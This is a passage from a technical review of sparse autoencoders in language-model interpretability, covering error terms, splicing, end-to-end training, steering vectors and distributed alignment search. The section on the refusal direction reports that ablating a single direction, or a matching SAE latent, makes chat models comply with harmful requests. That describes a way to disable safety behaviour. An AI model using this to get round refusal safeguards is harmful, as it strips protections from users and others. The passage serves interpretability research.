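Splicing removes the whole error term and measures the effect on text in general. Marks and colleagues looked for the internal quantities that matter for a particular task, and they kept the error terms in the analysis. They place SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, and treat each latent and each error term as a node in a graph. Because the error terms are included, the full graph computes exactly what the original model computes. A sparse feature circuit is the part of this graph that matters most for the task. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that a significant share of the causal effect passes through the errors and not through latents.

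To score a node, Marks and colleagues use pairs of sentences, for instance one with a singular and one with a plural subject. Let M be the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. A node's effect is the change in M when the node takes its value from the other sentence. For an error node, a gradient gives a cheap estimate:

effect of e ≈ ∇M · (e_source − e)

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to e. An error node contains d numbers and a latent only one, so a high score for an error node does not mean that any single direction in it matters more than a latent.

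Researchers later examined the error nodes in one of these circuits, which handles verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model has to prefer "go" to "goes". They measured how well a circuit performs by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_model − M_empty)

M_circuit is the value of M when all nodes outside the circuit take their average values, and M_empty is the value of M when all nodes take their average values. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

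The ratio can become extreme when the model itself gives the two verbs nearly equal probability, because the denominator is close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the third of the sentences on which the model was confident. This lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others, which the original average had hidden.

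They then set the residual stream's error nodes at the last token to their averages in all layers except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They hypothesized that the model uses these errors to compute one latent in layer 18 that signals a plural subject. If so, restoring this latent's normal value should raise faithfulness again, even with the errors still at their averages. Restoring that one latent was not enough, but restoring about 25 of the most important latents around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85.

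The result suggests that the model computes these latents partly from information that the SAEs in earlier layers miss. Someone who traced the circuit through latents alone would then find the signal for a plural subject in layer 18 but not its source. However, the experiment reveals little about what the earlier errors contain. The restored latents probably carry the subject's number, so restoring them gives the model the answer regardless of how it normally computes it. The researchers favour the idea that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, but ordinary features that the earlier SAEs failed to learn would produce the same result.

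Removing the errors from only a few neighbouring layers had a mild effect, but removing them from all eight layers from 11 to 18 was enough to lower faithfulness to about 0.3. Small effects are hard to interpret because other parts of a model often compensate for an ablation.

### Whether the error carries information

Removing the error term e could also break the computation even if e contained nothing about the subject or the verb. Later layers were trained on h, and ĥ may lie outside the range of activations they normally receive. For instance, its norm may be too small, or it may lack a component that is present on every token.

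Swapping errors between sentences helps to separate these explanations. If the error only kept the activation in its usual range, replacing it with the error from a similar sentence with a plural subject should not change the model's verb prediction. In the agreement circuit, taking an error node's value from the other sentence made that sentence's verb form more probable. Combining one sentence's reconstruction with another's error does produce an unusual activation, but it is hard to see why that alone would favour the other sentence's verb form. At least some of these errors therefore seem to contain information about the subject's number, though part of the damage from removing them may still come from moving the activation outside its usual range.

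*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) provides more direct evidence on the range. When an experimenter gradually moves a real activation towards another one, GPT-2's output hardly changes at first and then changes sharply. The paper finds similar plateaus around SAE reconstructions. When the target is a reconstruction, the sharp change comes at a slightly different point, and the model responds a little less. GPT-2 responds to reconstructions much as it does to its own activations, which weakens the objection for a single SAE. But the experiment on Gemma removed the errors of many layers at once, and small shifts could add up.

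The Gemma researchers also compared two ways of removing an error, setting it to its average over sentences and setting it to zero. The average keeps whatever all the sentences have in common, including any constant offset that later layers depend on. As expected, zero did more damage when they removed the errors of a few neighbouring layers. But when they removed nearly all the errors and restored later latents, zero allowed a better recovery, and restoring 100 latents brought faithfulness to 1.0. They had no explanation for this, and it does not fit a simple account in which the error mainly keeps activations in their usual range.

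The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the error to look for information in it. Given statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan", the classifiers had to recognise whether the statement was true, for example, or whether either Alice was speaking or the statement was true, but not both. At first, classifiers trained on the error did better than those trained on the reconstruction or the full activation. The advantage over the full activation was suspicious, and it disappeared when the researchers switched to logistic regression, with which the full activation gave the best results. Their first optimiser was sensitive to the length of its inputs, and the error terms were only about half as long as the activations. The classifiers therefore do not show that the error specialises in any kind of information. Even a successful classifier would show only that the information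 is present, and the exchange of errors is better evidence that the model uses it.

### Splitting the error along the gradient

Engels and colleagues had split the error into a part that is linear in the activation and a part that is not. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, split it by its effect on the prediction. Let J be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and g the gradient of J with respect to the activation h. Then

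e∥ = (g·e / ‖g‖²) g

e⊥ = e − e∥

Only the component along g affects J when the change in the activation is very small. Zeng and colleagues add each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and measure the prediction loss.

They train a single TopK SAE on activations from one selected layer per token. To select the layer, they calculate g·h at every candidate layer, which estimates how much J would fall if the activation there were zero. They then standardise these scores and choose the layer with the highest one. During splicing, the SAE's reconstruction replaces each token's activation only at its selected layer. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with candidate layers 3 to 11, 16,384 latents and k = 64, this lowered the prediction loss by 0.20 compared with the original model. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10.

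| Activation passed on | Change in loss relative to ĥ |
|---|---|
| ĥ + e∥ | −0.11 |
| ĥ + e⊥ | +0.33 |
| ĥ + e∥ + e⊥ = h | about +0.20 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the SAE improves predictions by removing a part of the activation that is orthogonal to the prediction. Some of this result follows almost automatically from how they split the error. The average cosine similarity between e and g has an absolute value of 0.0103, so e∥ is about 1% as long as e. Adding e⊥ back restores nearly the whole original activation, which has a higher loss than the reconstruction, so the loss had to rise. It rises further than 0.20 because the small part along the gradient is still missing.

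The noticeable effect of such a short vector is also unsurprising, because the vector lies along the direction to which J is most sensitive. Adding it can raise or lower the loss, because e∥ can point either way along g, and the reported averages are not enough to predict which will happen. The reconstruction's component along the gradient is typically 1.28 times as long as the activation's, so if both components pointed towards a better prediction, adding the difference back would make the prediction worse. The measured loss fell, perhaps because the two components often point the other way, or because a few tokens with large gradients dominate the average.

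By construction, e⊥ has no first-order effect on J, yet adding it changes the loss by 0.33 because the step is too long for the gradient at h to predict its effect. With k = 64, the error is roughly half as long as the normalised activation (about 24% of its squared length). Zeng and colleagues repeated the split with a subspace of up to four gradient directions instead of one, and the results hardly changed. A change orthogonal to the gradient can therefore still affect the prediction a great deal, so the split does not separate what affects the prediction from what does not.

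The method selects layers using the correct next token, but Zeng and colleagues found the same improvement when they used the model's own most probable token instead. Selection alone doesn't produce the improvement. When they applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately on each layer, splicing raised the loss by 0.08.

The improvement comes from tokens that the model already predicts correctly, where the loss fell by 0.44. On other tokens, it rose by 0.14. We would see this pattern if splicing made the model more confident in its first choice, whether right or wrong. The KL divergence from the original model's output was also about 4.5 times as large as with the ordinary TopK SAE. The lower loss is useful if the aim is better prediction, but a researcher studying how the original model computes its output needs the spliced model to reproduce the original's mistakes too.

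### Training on the model's output

An SAE can also learn directly from what happens after splicing. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. They keep the language model fixed, run it on the reconstruction, and train the SAE to minimise

KL divergence between the two outputs + λ · (sum of the latents)

This loss does not include the squared error of the reconstruction. The SAE can therefore drop a high-variance direction if later layers do not need it, unlike the compressor in the earlier example with three Gaussian components.

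The SAE might also reach the right output through a reconstruction quite unlike the original activation, for example if later layers process it with a transformation that normally serves another purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version of the loss, which adds the squared difference between the original model's activations and the spliced model's in all later layers. The table compares three SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6. Each started with 46,080 latents, 60 times the stream's 768 dimensions, and they raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

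| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both end-to-end versions raise the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs do. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice the training data noticeably improved the ordinary SAEs. So an ordinary SAE apparently uses many of its active latents for directions that contribute little to the output, as we would expect from the theory of reconstruction loss. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long, but its latents were no harder to describe in words.

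The SAE trained only on the output reconstructs activations much worse than an ordinary SAE, both at its own layer and in every later layer. The spliced model therefore reaches a similar output through different internal activations. Two such SAEs trained with different random seeds also learn quite different decoder directions. Adding the later activations to the loss makes the reconstruction errors in later layers very similar to those of an ordinary SAE, and makes the directions similar across seeds. Reconstruction at layer 6, the SAE's own layer, is still worse, as expected when an SAE can leave out directions that don't affect later layers.

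If an SAE was trained on the output, a good splicing score is weak evidence that its directions are the ones the model uses, because training optimised that score and the experiments with different seeds show that many dictionaries can achieve it. The evidence is stronger for an SAE trained to match later activations as well, because there are fewer ways to match a whole sequence of activations than to match the output alone.

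Lee and Heimersheim lengthened an end-to-end SAE's error by moving activations toward their reconstructions and then past them in the same direction. The output changed little at first, then abruptly from a distance of about 50. The average distance between two real activations is 82. These error directions therefore do affect the output. The SAE seems to have learned to place its reconstructions where the output stays almost the same, but nothing in its training controls what happens further out. They also found that steering along the decoder directions of end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than steering along those of ordinary SAEs. A suggested reason is that end-to-end directions are more evenly spread over the activation space and so more closely resemble isotropic noise.

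More recently, Zeng and colleagues added the KL divergence to the reconstruction loss when they fine-tuned their own SAE. They changed only the decoder, so the same latents were active as before. The KL divergence fell by 80%. Splicing had lowered the loss by 0.20 before fine-tuning, and afterward it raised the loss by 0.07. They take this as evidence that the earlier improvement depended on how the decoder directions aligned with the prediction. A simpler explanation is that an SAE trained to reproduce the original model's output also reproduces its loss. The experiment is more useful for showing that adjusting the decoder alone can bring the output much closer to the original.

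### Half-size and fourfold dictionaries in a forecasting model

If an SAE has fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, its reconstruction is constant along the directions outside its span. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested how much this matters in a one-layer transformer that forecasts time series such as weather and electricity use. The SAEs reconstruct the 32- to 256-dimensional activation inside the model's MLP. Yıldırım trained SAEs with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as dimensions and replaced the activation with each SAE's reconstruction, on eight datasets with four forecast horizons each.

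On average, the effect on forecasting error differed by only 0.214% between the smallest and the largest dictionary. The largest dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, so the forecasts apparently depended little on the additional detail they captured. Yıldırım concludes that these forecasting tasks do not require superposition. A model with fewer features than dimensions does not need to make features share dimensions.

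The average makes the difference look smaller than it is in some cases, because the activations contribute little to many of the forecasts. Setting all of them to zero raised the forecasting error by less than 10% in 18 of the 32 settings, and in three others it reduced the error. It is more informative to compare the damage from splicing with the damage from removing the activations completely:

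| Dataset and forecasting distance | Activations set to zero | Half-size SAE | Fourfold SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 steps | +131.4% | +3.28% | +2.89% |
| Traffic, 336 steps | +12.3% | +2.99% | +1.23% |
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer data), 96 steps | +7.0% | +0.01% | 0.00% |

For traffic, the half-size SAE loses about 24% of what the activations contribute, and the fourfold SAE about 10%. For electricity, both lose between 2% and 3%. Width therefore usually matters very little, though it does matter in some settings.

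The two dictionaries differ in more than their span. The L1 penalty kept L0 below 11 in every setting, so even the fourfold SAEs used only a few directions for each reconstruction. In the traffic example, the half-size SAE averaged 0.3 active latents, so on at least 70% of inputs it had none and returned the same constant vector. The forecasting error still rose by only 3%, so much of the block's contribution in this setting seems to be a constant that an SAE of any width can learn.

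These results are unlikely to carry over to the residual stream of a language model. Simple linear models do about as well as transformers on these forecasting benchmarks, whereas predicting text depends on very many words, facts and grammatical patterns. The location also matters, because a feed-forward block's output is added to the residual stream, which carries everything that later layers receive. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues needed nearly all of the stream's dimensions to recover 99% of the loss, and a half-size SAE could cover at most half of them.

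## Can SAE latents express causal directions found by other methods?

Splicing removes everything an SAE misses at once, so it cannot show whether the SAE misses one particular direction. To test that, researchers take a direction that they found without an SAE and that changes the model's behaviour, then try to rebuild it from a few latents. With no limit on the number of latents, an overcomplete SAE can almost always match the direction exactly. It is less certain that a sum of only a few latents comes close to the direction, that the encoder finds that sum, and that the sum has the same effect on the model.

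### Encoding a steering vector

A common way to find such a direction is to average the difference between activations on two sets of prompts:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ comes from prompts that show some behaviour and h⁻ from matching prompts that do not. Adding a multiple of v to the activation on other prompts makes the behaviour more likely, so v is called a steering vector. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) give two reasons why passing v through an SAE as if it were an activation fails as a way to interpret it.

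Their main example is a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They computed it from 340 pairs of multiple-choice prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with an SAE from Gemma Scope. For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros. The table lists the five latents that the steering vector activated most.

| Latent | Activation on the steering vector | Activation on the zero vector |
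|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Most of this code comes from the encoder's bias and has nothing to do with corrigibility. The steering vector v is much shorter than a normal activation, so the bias outweighs it. Making v longer does not help, because v lacks a component that activations have on every prompt. This component pushes the score of latent 4888 far below zero, and during training the latent acquires a large positive bias that offsets this effect. Subtracting h⁻ from h⁺ removes the component, but the encoder still adds the bias, so the latent switches on.

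The other reason is that latent activations cannot be negative. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so their weights in v should be negative. The encoder sets these weights to zero and may activate unrelated latents instead. For example, latent 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts but not on the corrigible ones. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, so subtracting the first direction adds a component along the second. The SAE therefore set latent 14004 to zero and activated latent 3517, which rarely fires on either kind of prompt.

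Encoding first and subtracting afterwards avoids both problems. Since h = ĥ + e on every token and b_dec cancels,

v = Σ (average zᵢ⁺ − average zᵢ⁻) dᵢ + average of (e⁺ − e⁻)

holds exactly. The encoder receives only real activations, the weights can have either sign, and the last term is the part of v that the SAE misses. Mayne and colleagues suggest taking the difference of the codes as future work and warn that it brings in the SAE's errors on both prompts. It also gives no indication of which latents are responsible for the steering, so the latents still have to be tested in the model.

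### Anger and weddings

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports such tests on GPT-2 XL. The SAE had 131,072 latents, most of them dead, and about 60 were active per token. The researchers varied the strength of each steering vector and measured how often completions contained words from a target list and how much the vector raised the model's loss on ordinary text. They counted a vector as better if it produced more target words at the same loss.

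The anger vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the most active latent accounted for 16% of the summed activation. Adding only this latent's decoder direction worked better than adding the whole vector. The SAE had learned a useful direction but had not reproduced the steering vector, most of which was apparently unnecessary for producing angry words. The examples also used a strength more than 30 times the latent's value in the reconstruction, far beyond what the model would normally receive.

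The wedding vector, the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", was harder to reproduce. Keeping only the latents with an obvious meaning, such as those for "wedding" or "talk", gave a much worse vector. The difference between the two full reconstructions was worse at medium strengths and slightly better at small and large ones. When the researchers kept only the largest latents in this difference, the result improved drastically once they included three to five latents that were active only on the negative prompt. This fits Mayne and colleagues' point about negative weights, although the researchers could not explain why these latents mattered.

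Using the SAE to edit the original vector had a clearer benefit. Two latents responded only to the spaces that padded one prompt to the length of the other. Removing their directions from the wedding vector improved it, without requiring the SAE to reconstruct the rest of the vector.

The same update replaces the encoder with a search for the best short sum, as Engels and colleagues did, and tests this on ordinary activations. On a one-layer model, the search recovered more of the loss than the encoder did with the same number of active latents, while a random dictionary of the same size did very poorly. In a close examination of one latent, the search and the encoder agreed when the latent was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weak. The small terms in a decomposition may therefore depend on the method used to compute it.

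A similar search on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave different results for different behaviours. Two latents reproduced a vector for refusing harmful requests, and removing their combined direction suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the original vector. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, a combination of three latents steered the model less effectively than the original vector. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no sparse combination of latents that reproduced sycophancy steering at all.

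### The refusal direction and the training data

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. They compute it as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they remove it at every layer and token, the model mostly complies with harmful requests. Because this direction affects refusal so strongly, an SAE trained on such a model ought to have a latent for it.

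*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) shows that this depends on the training text. The paper compares two SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million training tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and documents, and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 81%.

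The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers encoded 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, took the difference between the two average codes, and kept the k latents with the largest differences. They fitted new weights to bring the weighted sum of these latents' decoder directions as close as possible to the refusal direction. A single latent from the chat SAE did better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

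In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's best-aligned decoder direction from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the Pile SAE's best-aligned direction was less effective. The chat SAE's latent was mostly active at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse, while the Pile SAE's latent was active on words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred.

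The earlier formula for a latent's gain, p(a − λ/2)², would predict this. Harmful instructions are rare on the web, so p is small and a latent for them hardly lowers the training loss. Text about harm in general is more common and gets a latent. A wider SAE might have room for both, but Kissane and colleagues did not test this. They found that the data mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data with the base model's activations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model's activations.

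The experiment used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed. This is less of a worry than it would be with TopK SAEs, because Kissane and colleagues used ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds than TopK SAEs. More specialised data is also not always better. Someone replying in the comments under Kissane and colleagues' post guesses that an SAE trained only on examples of refusal might split refusal into many narrow latents.

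There is also more than one refusal direction that an SAE latent could match. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. An SAE latent could therefore have a low cosine similarity with one refusal direction and still control refusal well.

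Even a perfect decomposition of the refusal direction into SAE latents would not explain what leads the model to refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* treats this as a separate problem and looks for the latents in Gemma 2 2B that cause the model to produce the refusal direction. These may differ from the latents whose decoder directions sum to the refusal direction.

### Distributed alignment search step by step

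A steering vector shows that a direction can change the output, but not which variable the model stores there. DAS can test a hypothesis about this, for example that a model stores the country of a city in some subspace of the residual stream. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a source prompt about Tokyo and save the activation h_source.
2. Run it on a base prompt about Toronto and stop at the same layer and token, with activation h.
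3. Replace the part of h that lies in the subspace with the same part of h_source, which gives h′ = h + RᵀR(h_source − h). The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace.
4. Run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the output with the prediction. Asked for the country, the model should now answer "Japan".
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs of cities.

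The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The pairs should also include prompts whose answer must not change. For example, if the intervention transfers only the country, the model should still place Toronto in North America. Without such prompts, DAS could score 100% by replacing the entire activation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this score assumes different variables correspond to separate parts of the activation. This may not be true of real networks. A model could store only the country and compute the continent from it in a later layer, in which case no edit to a subspace would change one without the other.

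### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran this test with four public SAEs. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, which gave 1,600 pairs for each of the two variables. For the SAEs, they trained a mask that selects which latents to take from the source prompt. They used masks over individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, as a baseline and DAS as an upper reference.

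The disentangle score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the chosen variable and one for preserving the other. The middle columns of the table show both accuracies, as percentages, for interventions on the country at layer 1.

| Units exchanged | Country changed | Continent preserved | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
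| TopK SAE (OpenAI) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| ReLU SAE (Bloom) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| End-to-end SAE, output only | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| End-to-end SAE, output and later activations | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

Braun and colleagues trained the last two SAEs on the model's output. No SAE performs nearly as well as DAS, and only OpenAI's performs as well as the neurons.

The OpenAI SAE scores about the same as the neurons, but it may not separate a city's country from its continent at all. Exchanging the whole activation would always change the country, and it would preserve the continent whenever both cities are on the same one. The neuron mask for changing only the country came close to this, exchanging 89% of the coordinates. In the reverse task, where the continent should change and the country should stay, the mask exchanged only 12% and scored 48% on the continent and 97% on the country. If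 a little under half of the pairs share a continent, the neurons' scores are roughly what you would get by exchanging everything in the first task and nothing in the second.

The comparison also disadvantages the SAEs, because the exchanges seem to discard the error term. If they kept it, a mask that exchanged no latents would preserve the country on every pair. In the reverse task at layer 1, the Bloom SAE preserved the country on only 52% of pairs, and its reconstruction alone kept 47% of the model's knowledge of these cities. Its low score therefore includes the damage from splicing in the reconstruction. The SAE in the last row does not fit this pattern. Its reconstruction destroyed nearly all of the knowledge, but exchanging its latents still changed the country on 86% of pairs. Exchanging latents while keeping the error term would show how well they separate country from continent without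 the damage from reconstruction.

DAS also has an advantage, because it learns its directions for this task while the SAEs learned theirs from general text. The test pairs are new, but they involve the same 40 cities as the training pairs. Many subspaces of a 768-dimensional space could fit 40 activations, so one that works for these cities may not work for others. The result shows that some subspaces control the two answers almost independently for these cities, and that the mask did not find latents that do the same.

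### Supervised dictionaries for one task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) got better results with SAEs on indirect object identification, a task whose mechanism researchers already understood fairly well. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once.

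They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations on all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The result is a dictionary with known meanings, in which

h ≈ average + u(Mary) + u(John) + u(Mary first)

The edit that changes Mary to Alice adds u(Alice) − u(Mary) to the original activation, which leaves the error term unchanged. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from the Alice sentence.

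For the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues allowed a change of two latents, normally one removed and one added. They chose the latents that brought the activation closest to the one from the Alice sentence, regardless of whether these latents had a clear meaning. This allows for SAEs that divide up the information differently from the three attributes. It could also reward an SAE for overwriting everything. An SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order could turn any sentence into any other by exchanging a single latent, without separating the attributes at all. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed:

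weight of latent i = zᵢdᵢ · (ĥ − b_dec) / ‖ĥ − b_dec‖²

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. An edit is good if it is accurate and removes little weight.

Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, and especially TopK SAEs, did about as well as the dictionary, at least when the latents did not have to match a known attribute. In a control, an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse than one with learned directions, so the choice of latents cannot explain the whole result.

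But the conditions were unusually favourable. Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs only on sentences from this task and gave the TopK SAEs three active latents, one for each attribute. Ordinary SAEs trained on general text did even worse at editing than those trained on the task. The activations came from attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, rather than the whole residual stream, which carries much more information. SAE latents can thus express causal directions about as well as a supervised method can when the data are narrow and the number of active latents suits the task, but neither condition held for Chaudhary and Geiger's SAEs.

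### Distilling a subspace into a few latents

DAS and SAEs can also be combined. Causal sparse distillation, described in two abstracts for ICML 2026, starts with a subspace that a method like DAS has found, then searches an existing SAE for a small set of latents that reproduces the effects of exchanging that subspace. Its main measure is the share of the original effect that remains when the exchange is limited to these latents.

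*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* tests the method on 16 synthetic settings in which the correct latents are known. Some settings include distractors, which are latents that correlate with the correct ones but have no effect of their own. A version of the method with an L1 penalty identified the correct latents without a mistake. Two simpler methods failed, including the kind of learned mask that Chaudhary and Geiger used, so their mask may have missed better latents in the same SAEs.

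In Gemma and Qwen models, the share of the effect that a few latents recover varies a lot between sites. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* reports that two properties of the decoder predict this share. One is how closely the span of the K selected decoder directions aligns with the DAS subspace. The other is the decoder's stable rank, usually defined as the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A low stable rank means the decoder directions are concentrated along a few dimensions.

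The researchers tested the prediction by leaving out one case at a time, fitting a model to the others, and predicting the missing case. The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² was 0.89 for the two decoder properties, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.95. Leaving out all cases from one language model at a time gave an R² of 0.80. With the language model's size as the only predictor, R² was −2.00, so the squared errors were three times as large as those from always guessing the mean.

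The first property makes this result less surprising. If the span of the selected decoder directions is nearly perpendicular to the DAS subspace, exchanging those latents cannot move the activation far within the subspace. The result is still useful because a researcher can calculate both properties before running the distillation. It also suggests that a subspace's position relative to the dictionary matters more than the language model's size.

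### How much random latents recover

A high recovery score can mislead, because enough random latents will recover part of almost any direction. Let v be a vector of length one and let P project onto K dimensions chosen at random. The squared components of v along d perpendicular directions add up to 1. None of these directions is special, so each squared component averages 1/d, and

average of ‖Pv‖² = K/d

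In Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, 64 random dimensions contain on average 2.8% of the squared length of a direction v, and 1,024 contain 44%. With 1,024, the cosine similarity between v and its projection is about 0.67, which might look like a meaningful match. Swapping the activation within these 1,024 dimensions would move it 44% of the way along v. If the model changes its answer before the activation has moved that far, random dimensions will appear to contain the variable.

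The two abstracts report controls of this kind, in which K random latents replace the K selected ones. On multiple-choice questions, the selected latents did better than the random ones at some sites. On RAVEL, the benchmark from which Chaudhary and Geiger took their cities, random latents could do as well as selected ones, so high recovery there does not show that the selected latents are related to the variable. In one 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a working subspace that a few latents could not reproduce.

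A random control can also be too easy to beat. If 70 of 16,384 latents are active on a token, a random set of 64 will include an active latent on only about a quarter of tokens. Exchanging latents that are zero on both prompts does nothing, so almost any selection would look good by comparison. The random latents need to be active about as often as the selected ones.

Selecting latents by their alignment with v gives them a further advantage. If the 64 directions best aligned with v are picked from 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, their span contains about 22% of v's squared length by a rough calculation, even though the dictionary is unrelated to v. The span of 64 others from the same dictionary contains about 2.8%, so comparing the two sets would make the selection look meaningful. A stricter control applies the same selection procedure to a random dictionary, as Makelov and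 colleagues did with their fixed decoder.

### When a DAS direction misleads

So far DAS has served as the standard for judging SAEs, but a subspace can pass its test without playing a part in the model's normal computation. Makelov and others argued this in 2023 with a network that has three hidden numbers. For an input x, these are

h = (x, x, 0), and the output is y = h₁ + 2h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₁. The second number varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The third would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

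We can now exchange activations along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, with x = 1 in the base run and x = −1 in the source run. The difference between the two activations is (−2, −2, 0), and its component along v is (0, −1, −1). The activation changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. We would predict this result if v stored x, but h₁, which normally carries x, has not changed. The output changes because h₂ varies with x and h₃ affects the output.

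The researchers found a similar case in a middle-layer MLP of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had not linked to the task they studied, indirect object identification. Exchanging the MLP's whole activation between sentences with different name orders slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, by 0.4. Exchanging only the component along one direction found by DAS reduced the preference by 1.3. They could find such directions even in an MLP with random weights, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

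To detect the problem, they split v into two parts, one of which the MLP's output weights map to zero, so it cannot affect the output. If removing that part from v greatly weakens the effect of the exchange, they conclude that v relied on a combination like h₂ and h₃. In GPT-2, removing it weakened the effect by a factor of about 3.3.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct directions. In the small network, the correct direction is (1, 0, 0). The output weights are (1, 0, 2), and they pass on the part of the correct direction equal to (0.2, 0, 0.4). Wu and colleagues calculate that an exchange along this part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the correct direction fails the test.

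Their calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, but an ordinary exchange uses a direction of length one. If we rescale the vector to length one, the exchange keeps 100% of the effect, contrary to their remark that rescaling would make the failure worse. The misleading direction then also keeps 100%, because the part along the output weights completely determines this network's single output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than the correct one. The test therefore cannot identify the correct direction in this example with or without rescaling, though it may work better in a real MLP with hundreds of outputs.

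Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. At the MLP sites, the learned direction produced the predicted name on at most 4.2% of pairs, while the model solves 91.6% of the task. They take this to mean that the search found nothing, and mention scores of about 85% from their own work on another model. Their more basic objection is to the word "illusion", arguing that the exchange does have the effect and that its success is a fact about the network. This answers the objection for someone who only wants to control the output, but the direction would still mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally computes that output.

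The same problem affects comparisons with SAEs. Activations never vary along a direction like h₃, so an SAE can't reduce its reconstruction loss by learning a latent for it. If DAS relies on such a direction, the SAE's failure to express it is not evidence of a flaw in the SAE. Before concluding that the SAE is at fault, a researcher should check that the DAS subspace also works on new inputs and that the exchanged activations stay in the range the model normally produces.

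### Steering benchmarks

Steering benchmarks score the text a model writes rather than comparing directions with a reference. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) adds a direction for a concept while the model answers an instruction. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. SAEs did poorly compared with simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

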